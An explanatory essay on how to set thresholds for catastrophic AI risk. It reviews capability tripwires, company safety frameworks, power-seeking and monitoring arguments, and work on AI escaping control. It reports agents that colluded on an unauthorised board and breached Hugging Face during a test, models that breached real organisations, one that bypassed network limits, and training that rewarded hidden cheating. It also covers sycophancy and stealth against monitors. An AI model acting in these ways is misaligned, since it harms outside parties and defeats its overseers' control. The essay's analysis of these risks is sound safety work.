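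Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects biologists to send their questions to an agent, which will use a set of narrow tools and explain the results in plain language. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, where he made the prediction, adds that most of the specialised tools are open source and have no guardrails. The Belfer Center attributes the risk to a different combination: general models, biological data and manufacturing. It considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate danger.

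The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes lowering barriers from "raising the ceiling of harm", which means making worse weapons possible even for skilled people. This distinction helps settle how far Transformer is right. A skilled attacker may need only a better narrow tool, in which case it doesn't matter whether the AI can reason generally. A novice also needs help with everything around the tool, which a general system is much better able to give. Even that help might not require general reasoning in Ruthenis's sense, since picking a tool and formatting its input could be routine work that training has already covered.

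### From a feared outcome to a rule

Developers who take the skill-by-skill view have to turn it into rules. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes how they might do it, using "tripwire" to mean a capability threshold that triggers burdensome precautions.

The process begins with a harmful outcome, such as an amateur releasing a biological weapon. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion. These figures are ten and a hundred times the property damage that California's law counts as catastrophic. He also asked whether society would adapt before the damage grew that large. AI-assisted fraud doesn't qualify, because banks would spend more on detecting it after the first incidents.

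The developer then identifies the ability that would make the outcome feasible, which here is advising a nonexpert on producing and releasing such a weapon. Next, it works out the safeguards. If they are quick and cheap, the developer can adopt them now and doesn't need a tripwire. Safeguards against weapons advice are difficult, because the model must reliably refuse dangerous requests without refusing almost everything, and the developer must prevent theft of the weights.

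Finally, someone has to be able to tell whether a model has the ability. Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could, in principle, run and use for key decisions. For weapons advice, the model might guide an amateur through a safe task of similar difficulty. This would be slow and expensive, so companies mostly use cheaper tests, such as written questions. A model that can't answer the questions almost certainly can't guide the amateur, but a model that can answer them may still fail, because guiding someone takes more than knowing the answers. Once models improve enough to do well on the cheaper tests, the company has to run the limit eval or assume that the model has the ability. If the model passes the limit eval, Karnofsky thinks the company should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability.

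Karnofsky used this method to draw up six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for advice to nonexperts and one for help to a state programme with moderate resources. Two concern cyberattacks, one for help to a similar state programme and one for much faster discovery or exploitation of software flaws. The other two are much more cost-effective persuasion and the automation of AI research. He calls the list a sketch and says that further analysis may undermine any item on it.

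Even a list of separate skills depends on some assumption about which abilities arrive together. Karnofsky chose AI research, the last item on his list, to represent the many different risks that might come from an AI able to do research in many fields. He also dropped some other abilities because an item already on the list would give early warning of them.

### What the companies' thresholds cover

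Karnofsky quotes the weapons thresholds that three companies were using in 2024, which differ in the users they cover. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. OpenAI's threshold covered models that help an expert develop a novel threat, or help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Anthropic's covered models that would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks alone. A model that helped only experts, and only with novel threats, would have met OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's threshold for non-experts.

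By spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were classifying biological risk more similarly. NTI reports that they placed Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in equivalent categories. Both models gave meaningful help to users with some technical background but fell short of expert-level help with novel catastrophic weapons.

The boundaries between categories are still hard to locate. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a safety document that accompanies a release, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. Both statements may be correct, but an outsider who knew only the first could not have worked out the second.

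### OpenAI's cyber levels, from High to Critical

OpenAI's recent cybersecurity decisions show a threshold in use. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of cybersecurity capability. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, presumably because a stolen model could do great damage even if it had never been released.

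On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the model's system card, this was a precaution. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. Reuters reported that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

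The two levels were less than seven months apart. OpenAI acted before it had proof that a model had the dangerous ability, as Karnofsky thinks a company should once tests stop being reassuring. The thresholds also led to safeguards aimed at a particular danger, so OpenAI could restrict hacking and still let people use Astra for other work. However, the company wrote the levels, judged whether its own model had reached them and chose the response, so the arrangement depends heavily on how precise the rules are.

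### How precise the rules are

Independent reviewers have given the companies' safety policies low scores. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' published policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice already in use for each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't due only to impossibly strict criteria.

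Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" in commitments about major decisions, including whether to pause development. They graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they did so before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. But experts made a similar complaint about risk limits to NTI in spring 2026. They said the field had produced many test results without first agreeing how much risk was tolerable, which left policymakers unable to act on the results.

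In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked a wider group what good thresholds would look like. The team included researchers from GovAI, Oxford and the OECD. It invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and the 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

The experts favoured the skill-by-skill approach. They agreed that different capabilities should have different thresholds (an average of 1.06) and that companies should base these on threat models, which are accounts of how an ability could lead to harm (1.05). But they also agreed that the weaknesses of existing tests make such thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21), and that many risks have no agreed threat model (1.06).

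Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and disagreed most strongly with letting AI companies set them alone (−1.43). Those from private companies were less worried about the tests, averaging 0.67 compared with 1.46 for everyone else. They were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a threshold.

The survey is weaker evidence for thresholds in general. Schuett and colleagues never explicitly asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied it. Some participants raised doubts about thresholds anyway.

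### Dangers that nobody listed

The main objection to watching skills one by one is that people can only list the dangers they have thought of. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) discuss five dangerous capabilities: deception, situational awareness, power seeking, autonomous replication and agency. None of these is among Karnofsky's six tripwires. The lists have different purposes, since Grey and Segerie cover biological and cyber misuse separately, but a company that tested only for Karnofsky's items could miss all five. Grey and Segerie say their list is far from complete, and they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into any one category.

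Transformer's article gives a smaller-scale example. OpenAI's GPT-4o was extremely sycophantic, and this may have played a significant role in several suicides. Persuasion is on Karnofsky's list, but his tripwire measures how cheaply a professional campaign can change votes or other behaviour. A chatbot that tells distressed people what they want to hear could do harm without coming near that threshold.

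Combinations are another weak point. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a general agent and a biological tool may together have abilities that tests of either one alone don't reveal. A company could test its agent and a university its protein model, and both could honestly report finding nothing alarming.

Developers could make their lists less likely to miss a danger by paying people to look for harms that no list contains. Stelling and colleagues graded companies on whether they had committed to identifying previously unknown risks, and most scored close to zero. Someone who favours watching general reasoning would say that a broad measure helps here, because a system that can learn any dangerous skill is a concern whether or not anyone has named the skill.

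One argument for watching skills separately is that developers can't use a general score to choose a safeguard, because it doesn't show which harm to guard against. Suppose a model's score rises by ten points. Its developer might need to block requests for hacking tools, consult virologists or protect the weights from theft, but couldn't tell which from the score. When OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity, it knew which requests to restrict. If it had known only that Astra was its most capable model, it would have had no basis for restricting some requests and not others.

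Governments already use one crude general measure, the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), but they were more open to using it to pick out models that need a closer look (0.68).

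A measure of general reasoning could play the same limited role. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that governments revise their expectations when AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, a fairly broad ability. But it would base safety measures on narrower questions, such as whether a new capability favours attackers over defenders in cybersecurity or defeats existing safeguards in biosecurity. Developers could then use a high general score to decide when to investigate, though they would still have to think of the right dangers to look for.

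## The case that planning and autonomy matter more than reasoning alone

A high score on tests of general reasoning shows that a system can solve many problems, but not what it will do when nobody has given it one. Imagine a system that answers any question better than the best expert and does nothing between questions. It could help a terrorist who asked the right things, but it could not escape its developers' control, because it never acts without a request. Researchers who find this example persuasive think general reasoning leads to loss of control only when combined with something else, such as the freedom to act alone or the habit of planning towards a goal. They disagree about what else is needed, and some don't think the system has to be fully general.

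### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre splits AGI into three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the most acute risks come from systems with high levels of all three. Humans have all three, which he thinks is why they are so effective and why current software can't simply replace them.

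A system that lacks one of the properties can still be impressive. A self-driving car has autonomy and may drive better than people do, but it can only drive. An AI personal assistant might be general and autonomous but not good enough at anything to cause much trouble. The most relevant case is a system that is general and highly capable but "passive", meaning largely unable to act independently. Aguirre thinks such systems could be very useful and still be controlled, because a person would make every important decision.

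Researchers from 13 countries, meeting in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety, used the same scheme. They added the example of a robotic lawn mower, which has a lot of autonomy but little else. They also judged that even a self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it would still be narrow.

Aguirre wants the law to follow this scheme by imposing strict liability on developers of systems that combine all three properties. They would have to pay for any harm their systems caused, even if they had not been careless. A developer could avoid this by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had strong enough guarantees of safety and control. He hopes companies would then choose to build these safer kinds of system.

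Aguirre thinks even the safer kinds of AI can do harm. He compares AI tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger. Someone with enough money could already try to hire chemists to make a weapon, but would struggle to find a team willing to do it. A skilled and obedient AI would remove that obstacle. He also thinks regulators should give extra scrutiny to an expert virology system, even if it is narrow and passive. The scheme is therefore mainly about loss of control, and on misuse he largely agrees with those who would monitor dangerous skills one by one.

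The scheme is easy to remember but doesn't identify exactly where the danger starts. Aguirre places full AGI at or above the level of top human experts in essentially all cognitive tasks, which he says no individual human reaches. A system well below that level could still break into computers or deceive its developers. He accepts that his categories are points on continuous spectra, and he asks for enormous care with anything that comes close to having all three properties.

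### A planner that understands power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asks more narrowly what a system would need before people had to worry about it permanently taking power from humanity. He focuses on systems that meet three conditions.

- **Advanced capabilities.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
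- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its models are good enough to show, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

Carlsmith offers a rough test for strategic awareness. A system must be able to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use this knowledge when it makes plans.

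A system that meets these conditions has a reason to seek power as well as to avoid shutdown, since power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system that doesn't seek power may cause a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't fight back when people try to stop it. He therefore finds it much harder to see how people would fail to contain that harm before it threatened everyone.

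A general reasoner could fail the planning condition even if it wrote excellent plans. A language model asked for a business plan may produce a good one without choosing its words to advance any objective of its own. AlphaGo does plan, but it lacks strategic awareness.

Carlsmith's planning condition is broad. A system can meet it without having long-term goals or being able to modify itself. It can also meet the condition if it plans only when given a task, or even if it can only answer questions. A system that is passive in Aguirre's sense might therefore meet Carlsmith's condition.

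General reasoning is not one of the three conditions, and Carlsmith says the capabilities he means need not amount to AGI. But strategic awareness requires a fairly broad model of the world, since power over people involves computers, money, institutions and human behaviour. A system with no generality could hardly have such a model, though the conditions don't require it to be good at everything.

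Carlsmith says his conditions deliberately lean towards "necessary" rather than "sufficient", and that some systems that meet them might not be very threatening. He has never heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of risk, and he doubts that one exists. If he is right, general reasoning can't be such a threshold.

### Which abilities bring which problems

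Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a page that readers attribute to Yudkowsky, lists properties that would make an AI system powerful enough to need special safety methods. It matches these properties with the problems they bring and does not try to find a single threshold. The properties include learning new domains, understanding human minds well enough to manipulate them, improving itself, and mastering a technology such as self-replicating manufacturing.

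The clearest example is the off-switch, which developers have to think about once a system has "big-picture strategic awareness" and also chooses actions by working backwards from its goals across many domains. According to the page, a system might understand the big picture roughly, and so have a motive to avoid shutdown, before it had enough knowledge of computer security to prevent it. Developers might then discover the motive before the system could act on it, but only if they had a way to detect it.

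Arbital includes general intelligence on its list because it is the most obvious route to many of the other properties. For example, a system that can learn any domain can learn that it has an off-switch. Arbital therefore gives more support to the claim about general reasoning than Carlsmith does, but not every item on its list requires general reasoning. An AI that could solve the engineering problems leading to molecular nanotechnology would matter enormously "regardless of its other cognitive performance levels".

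The page also describes a "behaviorist" AI, a type of general system that would be safer because it would have little ability to model human minds. It might be superb at engineering but unable to guess what its programmers hoped to see, so it would have more trouble deceiving them. But a general reasoner might learn psychology without being taught, so its developers would have to prevent it from doing so.

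### Better than the best groups of humans

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that people should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents rather than general reasoning. These agents would be better than the best groups of humans at taking strategic action in the real world. They would need the skills that world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have, such as predicting how people and organisations will behave, building coalitions, and planning over years while adjusting to events.

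The author argues that such an agent need not be an AGI by most definitions. It might be worse than a child at physically solving a Rubik's Cube, but it could pay or persuade someone to do it. An AGI would have many abilities that are irrelevant to taking power and that might be harder to build than the relevant ones. The author expects no existential risk from AI agents until their strategic ability reaches human level, and expects the risk to follow soon afterwards.

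As an example of a powerful general reasoner without this ability, the author imagines an AI that improves itself very quickly through research but has almost no chance to interact with people while it learns. It might become brilliant at science but remain poor at predicting or persuading anyone. The author thinks this is possible in principle but doesn't find it plausible.

Strategic ability in this sense depends on the agent's circumstances as well as its mind. An AI sealed inside a simulation that can't affect the outside world has none, however clever it is. A commenter objected that the existence of a small agent on a laptop with little money would hardly mean that humanity had lost. The author agreed, because an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups.

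This reply successfully defends the definition, but makes it less useful as a warning. Developers can test a model's skills before they release it, but they can't easily test what it will be able to do with money, allies and computing power it doesn't have yet. An agent that clearly met the definition would already have most of the power that people wanted to keep from it.

Another commenter pointed out that if people use AI to improve their own strategy, the best human groups will get better too, and AI agents might never overtake them. The author accepted this as a possible solution but doubted that it would work for long, since an AI could adopt most of the same aids, except those that change people biologically or connect directly to their brains.

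In all these accounts, catastrophe through loss of control requires an agent that has goals and can use what it knows about the world. The accounts differ on how general the agent has to be. Aguirre's requires breadth in nearly everything, Carlsmith's requires only enough to understand power and excel at something that brings it, and the strategic proposal requires only the skills of a very good leader.

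### A scientist that does not act

The best way to test this view is to try to build a general reasoner that lacks planning and autonomy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and colleagues, proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. The paper is a response to companies' growing focus on general agents that plan and act by themselves.

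Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Suppose a chemist asks whether a new compound is likely to damage the liver. The world model would supply theories about the compound that fit the evidence, and the inference machine would use them to estimate how likely the compound is to cause liver damage. The chemist would then decide what to do.

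Bengio and colleagues contrast a system trained to explain observations with systems that act in the world to imitate or please people. Training a system to please people may teach it to say whatever earns approval, an incentive that training it to explain observations should not create. They hope the explanatory system would help researchers make faster progress, including in AI safety.

The proposal would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI systems that do act. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action was to break a safety requirement. If the probability was too high, the action would not go ahead. The agent itself would be no safer, but developers could benefit from the proposal without giving up agents completely.

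In Aguirre's terms, Scientist AI would have generality and intelligence but not autonomy. A system that explained the world well would presumably know about data centres, electricity and the people who operate them, and it might predict better than any human what would happen if an AI tried to avoid shutdown. It would therefore have most of the knowledge that strategic awareness requires, and would be safe only because it did not use that knowledge to pursue anything. If it somehow began to plan, it would already have almost everything else that Carlsmith's conditions require.

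Planning could develop inside a system that only answers questions. Carlsmith points out that a sophisticated system might predict events better if it planned which data to examine and which lines of reasoning to follow. These plans would concern its own thinking rather than the world, and they need not lead to power-seeking. But they would weaken the claim that a good enough question-answerer contains no planner.

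People could also add the planning from outside. Carlsmith describes how a company might automate its chief executive's strategic work by combining simple systems. One would generate plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth would break the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. The combination pursues higher earnings even though no single system in it does. Someone could presumably do the same with a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a simple program carry out the answers.

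Scientist AI thus shows how a general reasoner might lack any goal that would set it against its developers. But someone else could still give it one, so developers would have to control who used it and what it was connected to. People could also misuse its answers, since an honest explanation of how a pathogen spreads is useful to an attacker as well as a doctor.

### Can developers keep the properties apart?

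If general reasoning always came with planning and autonomy, there would be little point in distinguishing them. General reasoning would be a good enough sign of danger, even if planning and autonomy caused the harm.

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect the properties to arrive together, and puts most weight on usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment or winning an election all involve predicting the results of different actions and choosing the best one. An AI that can't do this will be much less valuable, so companies have an incentive to build one that can. People can stay involved to make decisions, but they are slow, and competition will tend to push them out.

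Another reason is that the cheapest way to build a useful system may produce a planner even if the task doesn't require one. He compares this to customers who don't care whether their tables are flammable but get flammable ones because flammable wood is the cheapest material. In AI, the cheapest way to automate many jobs might be to train one general agent with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to each job. Training on huge amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep a model from learning about its own situation, because the text describes computers, AI companies and off-switches.

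Finally, the properties might appear by accident. If planning helps a model predict text, training it to do so could produce internal planning that its designers neither wanted nor noticed.

Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. He thinks people have a poor record when they argue that machines will need a certain ability for a task because humans do. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with a much less broad understanding of what is going on than one might have expected driving to require. When he wrote, nobody could tell whether a program that played the strategy game StarCraft at a high level was really planning. He would find it a "substantial source of comfort" if planners with strategic awareness turned out not to be especially useful.

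Later developments have weakened that reassurance. Aguirre observed in early 2025 that the big AI companies were putting vast resources into autonomous systems and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". He concedes that pushing hard on any one of his three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to be deliberately weak at planning, or training oracles to avoid questions about what to do.

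Neither researcher shows that the properties are inseparable. A developer can withhold internet access from a model, limit how long it works on a task, or require a person's approval for each step. But these are restrictions on a system that could do more, and removing them takes far less effort than building the system did. So anyone who relies on these restrictions to limit autonomy has to ask how long they will last and who can remove them.

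### Instrumental reasoning as a threshold

Google DeepMind has partly turned this view into a rule. In 2025 its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets the company's capability thresholds, included two levels of instrumental reasoning, which means working out that an intermediate step would help achieve a goal. For example, a system might work out that it should hide its activity because its overseers would stop it if they saw what it was doing.

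A model reaches Level 1 if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting where the model is running, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. At Level 2, the company can't rule out the danger even when it monitors the relevant outputs, including the model's written step-by-step reasoning.

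At Level 1, an automated monitor can read the model's written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. That is not enough at Level 2, and the company described the further safeguards as a matter for research. It also called the whole approach exploratory.

These levels are an unusual compromise in the debate. They set the threshold at a kind of reasoning, as people who worry about general reasoning would like, but one specific enough to test. A model could be excellent at chemistry and mathematics and stay below Level 1 because it was bad at working out where it was running. The levels are also close to Carlsmith's strategic awareness, but they add the skill needed to act on it undetected.

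They still measure only what a model can do. A model might reach Level 1 without having any goal that gave it a reason to hide. To find out whether the model would undermine control, a company would also have to study its behaviour, and in 2026 some of that behaviour took place outside the laboratory.

### The July breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack that had taken place on 11–13 July. Four days later OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. OpenAI published a technical report in August.

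The agents were being tested on their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation on 26 August which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

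Nobody at OpenAI had asked for any of this, so the agents clearly acted outside their instructions. They also appear to have done something close to what Carlsmith describes. Their task gave them an objective, they formed a view of what was keeping them from a good score, and they broke into another company's computers because that seemed likely to help. A passive system with the same knowledge could not have broken in by itself.

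Under METR's account, the agents need not have had any goal beyond the test, and wanting to know how a test is scored is far from wanting lasting power over people. But OpenAI took at least a week from the start of the attack to find out that its own agents were responsible, which would be a long time if a future system had more ambitious plans.

The number of agents also matters. Carlsmith allows for a planner made up of many interacting systems. In this case, several hundred agents cooperated even though their developer had meant to keep them apart. A safety test of each agent alone could easily have missed what they would do together.

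### Poor configuration or growing capability?

An essay in Breakthrough Journal blames the incident on how OpenAI trained and tested the agents. Training had rewarded cheating that went undetected, which taught the agents to cheat and to cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget. It put them in a poorly secured sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems) and deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. According to the essay, there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition.

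They also say that every high-profile incident has involved models in settings designed to test their limits, and that they know of no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They compare the tests to flights in which pilots push a prototype aircraft to extremes to find out how it fails. They would rather people worried about misuse, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Both authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, so their account of the training deserves less weight than the technical reports, but their explanation is reasonable.

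A similar disclosure by Anthropic supports them. On 30 July the company said that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency, which reported the disclosure, described the evaluations as misconfigured. If developers connect a hacking test to real computers by mistake, it is unsurprising for the model to hack one.

Other evidence suggests that capability matters as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity, turned off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside the scope of its task, in 29.2%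 of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks reach a victim through software or services that the victim relies on.

Astra completed the attack more than four times as often as Sol. This fits the idea that unauthorised action becomes more common as models become more capable, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The result also doesn't separate ability from inclination, since Sol may have attempted the attack less often or may have attempted it and failed. Because the environment was simulated and the filters were off, the percentages don't predict how often the released version of Astra would complete such an attack on a real company.

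The two explanations are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest. Poor configuration explains how the agents got out, and the rewards in their training may explain why they tried. But a weaker model in the same sandbox would have stayed inside because it could not have found a way out. Whether a sandbox is secure depends on the model it has to contain, so a configuration that was adequate for last year's models can be inadequate for newer ones.

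OpenAI had another failure after strengthening its controls on internal work in August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its network access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. The incident was much smaller than the July breach, and better engineering might have prevented it too. But if safety depends on keeping capable planners away from the outside world, developers have to get the engineering right every time they train or test one.

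## The case that no single line exists

The views described so far all assume that some property of an AI system marks the point at which it becomes catastrophically dangerous, though they disagree about which property. Other researchers doubt that such a point exists. Some think intelligence is too varied for anyone to identify a level at which it becomes dangerous. Others think danger depends mostly on a system's surroundings, or that the worst harm could build up from thousands of systems that are each fairly harmless. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

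### Strange intelligence

The philosopher Aaron Sloman argued that intelligence is better pictured as a space with many dimensions than as the single scale people often assume, with insects near the bottom and humans near the top. In his picture, AI moves in several directions at once. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, was better than every human at chess but had no ability in most other dimensions, and it couldn't move the pieces on a physical board.

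In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use this picture to argue against any definitive threshold. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environment. But there are a great many kinds of both, and nobody has a principled way to list or weight them. One reasonable set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, and another a very different score.

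Whether a system crosses a threshold based on its average score can depend on how each skill is weighted. Suppose system A scores 90 in virology, 40 in hacking and 50 in persuasion, while system B scores 50, 70 and 60. Both average 60, though they are dangerous in different ways. If hacking counts double, A's average falls to 55 and B's rises to 62.5. A rule requiring extra safeguards above 61 would then apply to B only because someone had decided that hacking was more important.

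Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". They expect AI systems to be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others, and to make bizarre mistakes even where they are strong. An otherwise reliable image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the system has no real understanding, but one group of researchers found that classifiers fooled by doctored images were responding consistently to features that people can't see. Humans have blind spots too, and nobody treats optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

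High scores deserve the same caution. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but those tests at best track some wider set of abilities in humans, and they needn't track the same abilities in a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also repeat the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people waiting for an AI that behaves just like a human may be caught off guard. A system could become very dangerous without ever resembling a person.

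### Does general intelligence exist?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly in December 2025 about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said it does not, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

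Neither LeCun's argument nor Hassabis's settles much about danger. LeCun is right that humans are specialised, but general reasoning requires a system to learn many domains, not all of them. Hassabis appeals to what a brain can do in principle, but, as cfoster0 objected to Ruthenis, some very simple systems are universal in principle and useless in practice.

Sceptics call general intelligence a myth because no mind can solve every problem. Defenders of the concept accuse them of a continuum fallacy. No single hair separates a bald man from a man with a full head of hair, but the two still look different.

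The charge succeeds against anyone who denies that generality matters just because it comes in degrees. It partly succeeds against Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who observe that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general" and want to abandon the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. A blurred boundary is a poor reason to give up a useful category. But they accept that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure, and their main argument is that generality has many dimensions. A regulator can choose a point on a single continuum and defend the choice, but with many dimensions the regulator first has to decide what to measure.

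Even so, having many dimensions doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. A system C that scores 90 in virology, 75 in hacking and 65 in persuasion is at least as good as A and B at everything, so it ranks above both under any weights that give each ability some importance. If each new generation of models improves on the last in nearly every respect, developers can say that general ability has risen without agreeing on the weights. Researchers use factor analyses of benchmark scores to study whether abilities do improve together, but neither answer would identify the level of ability at which danger begins.

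### Capability and power

The argument about surroundings would apply even if everyone agreed on how to measure intelligence. Its best-known version is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They split intelligence into capability (roughly, what a system can do) and power (roughly, how much influence it has over the world). In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they predict that control will remain mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of human work will be working with AI and controlling it.

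The essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes how this disagreement leads to different approaches to safety. People who fear superintelligence expect models to gain power more or less automatically as they become more capable, so they look for ways to keep control of powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and would rely on institutions, incentives and regulation.

*AGI is not a milestone*, a follow-up essay, argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. It says that if a company announced it had built AGI, by whatever definition, the announcement would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. One reason it gives is that new technology spreads slowly, and it predicts that AI will take decades to work its way through the economy. For example, Narayanan notes in a set of slides that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't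 spend their days answering bar exam questions.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to doubt sudden catastrophe. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needn't wait for hospitals to adopt the same model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so before any ordinary business had deployed them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises the related objection that gradual effects don't show that a technology resembles earlier ones.

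Better support for the argument comes from cases where a system's surroundings determined the danger and its intelligence hardly mattered. Nuclear early-warning systems had raised false alarms because of a moonrise and a flock of geese, but people were there to stop a response. The Strategic Defense Initiative, which the Reagan administration proposed in 1983, would have had to destroy missiles within seconds of launch, leaving no time for a person to intervene. Computer scientists who opposed it feared that a false alarm would start a nuclear war. The software would have been very unintelligent by today's standards, but its access to weapons would have made it dangerous.

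A highly intelligent system's surroundings can also limit the damage it could do. In a 2025 study discussed by Breakthrough Journal, RAND ruled out human extinction through an AI-assisted nuclear war because there aren't enough working warheads, though such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. A more intelligent AI couldn't cause extinction this way unless it could also get more warheads built.

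*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists agency, resources, delegated authority and coordination with other systems as things that can turn cognitive ability into practical effect. A model that recommends a payment may be as capable as one that can make the payment, but the second model's errors take effect before anyone has reviewed them. A model doesn't need everything on the list to cause harm, since a person can act on its bad advice even if it has no authority. The paper concludes that even superhuman cognitive performance doesn't establish existential danger by itself.

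### Is there a level that no ordinary setting makes safe?

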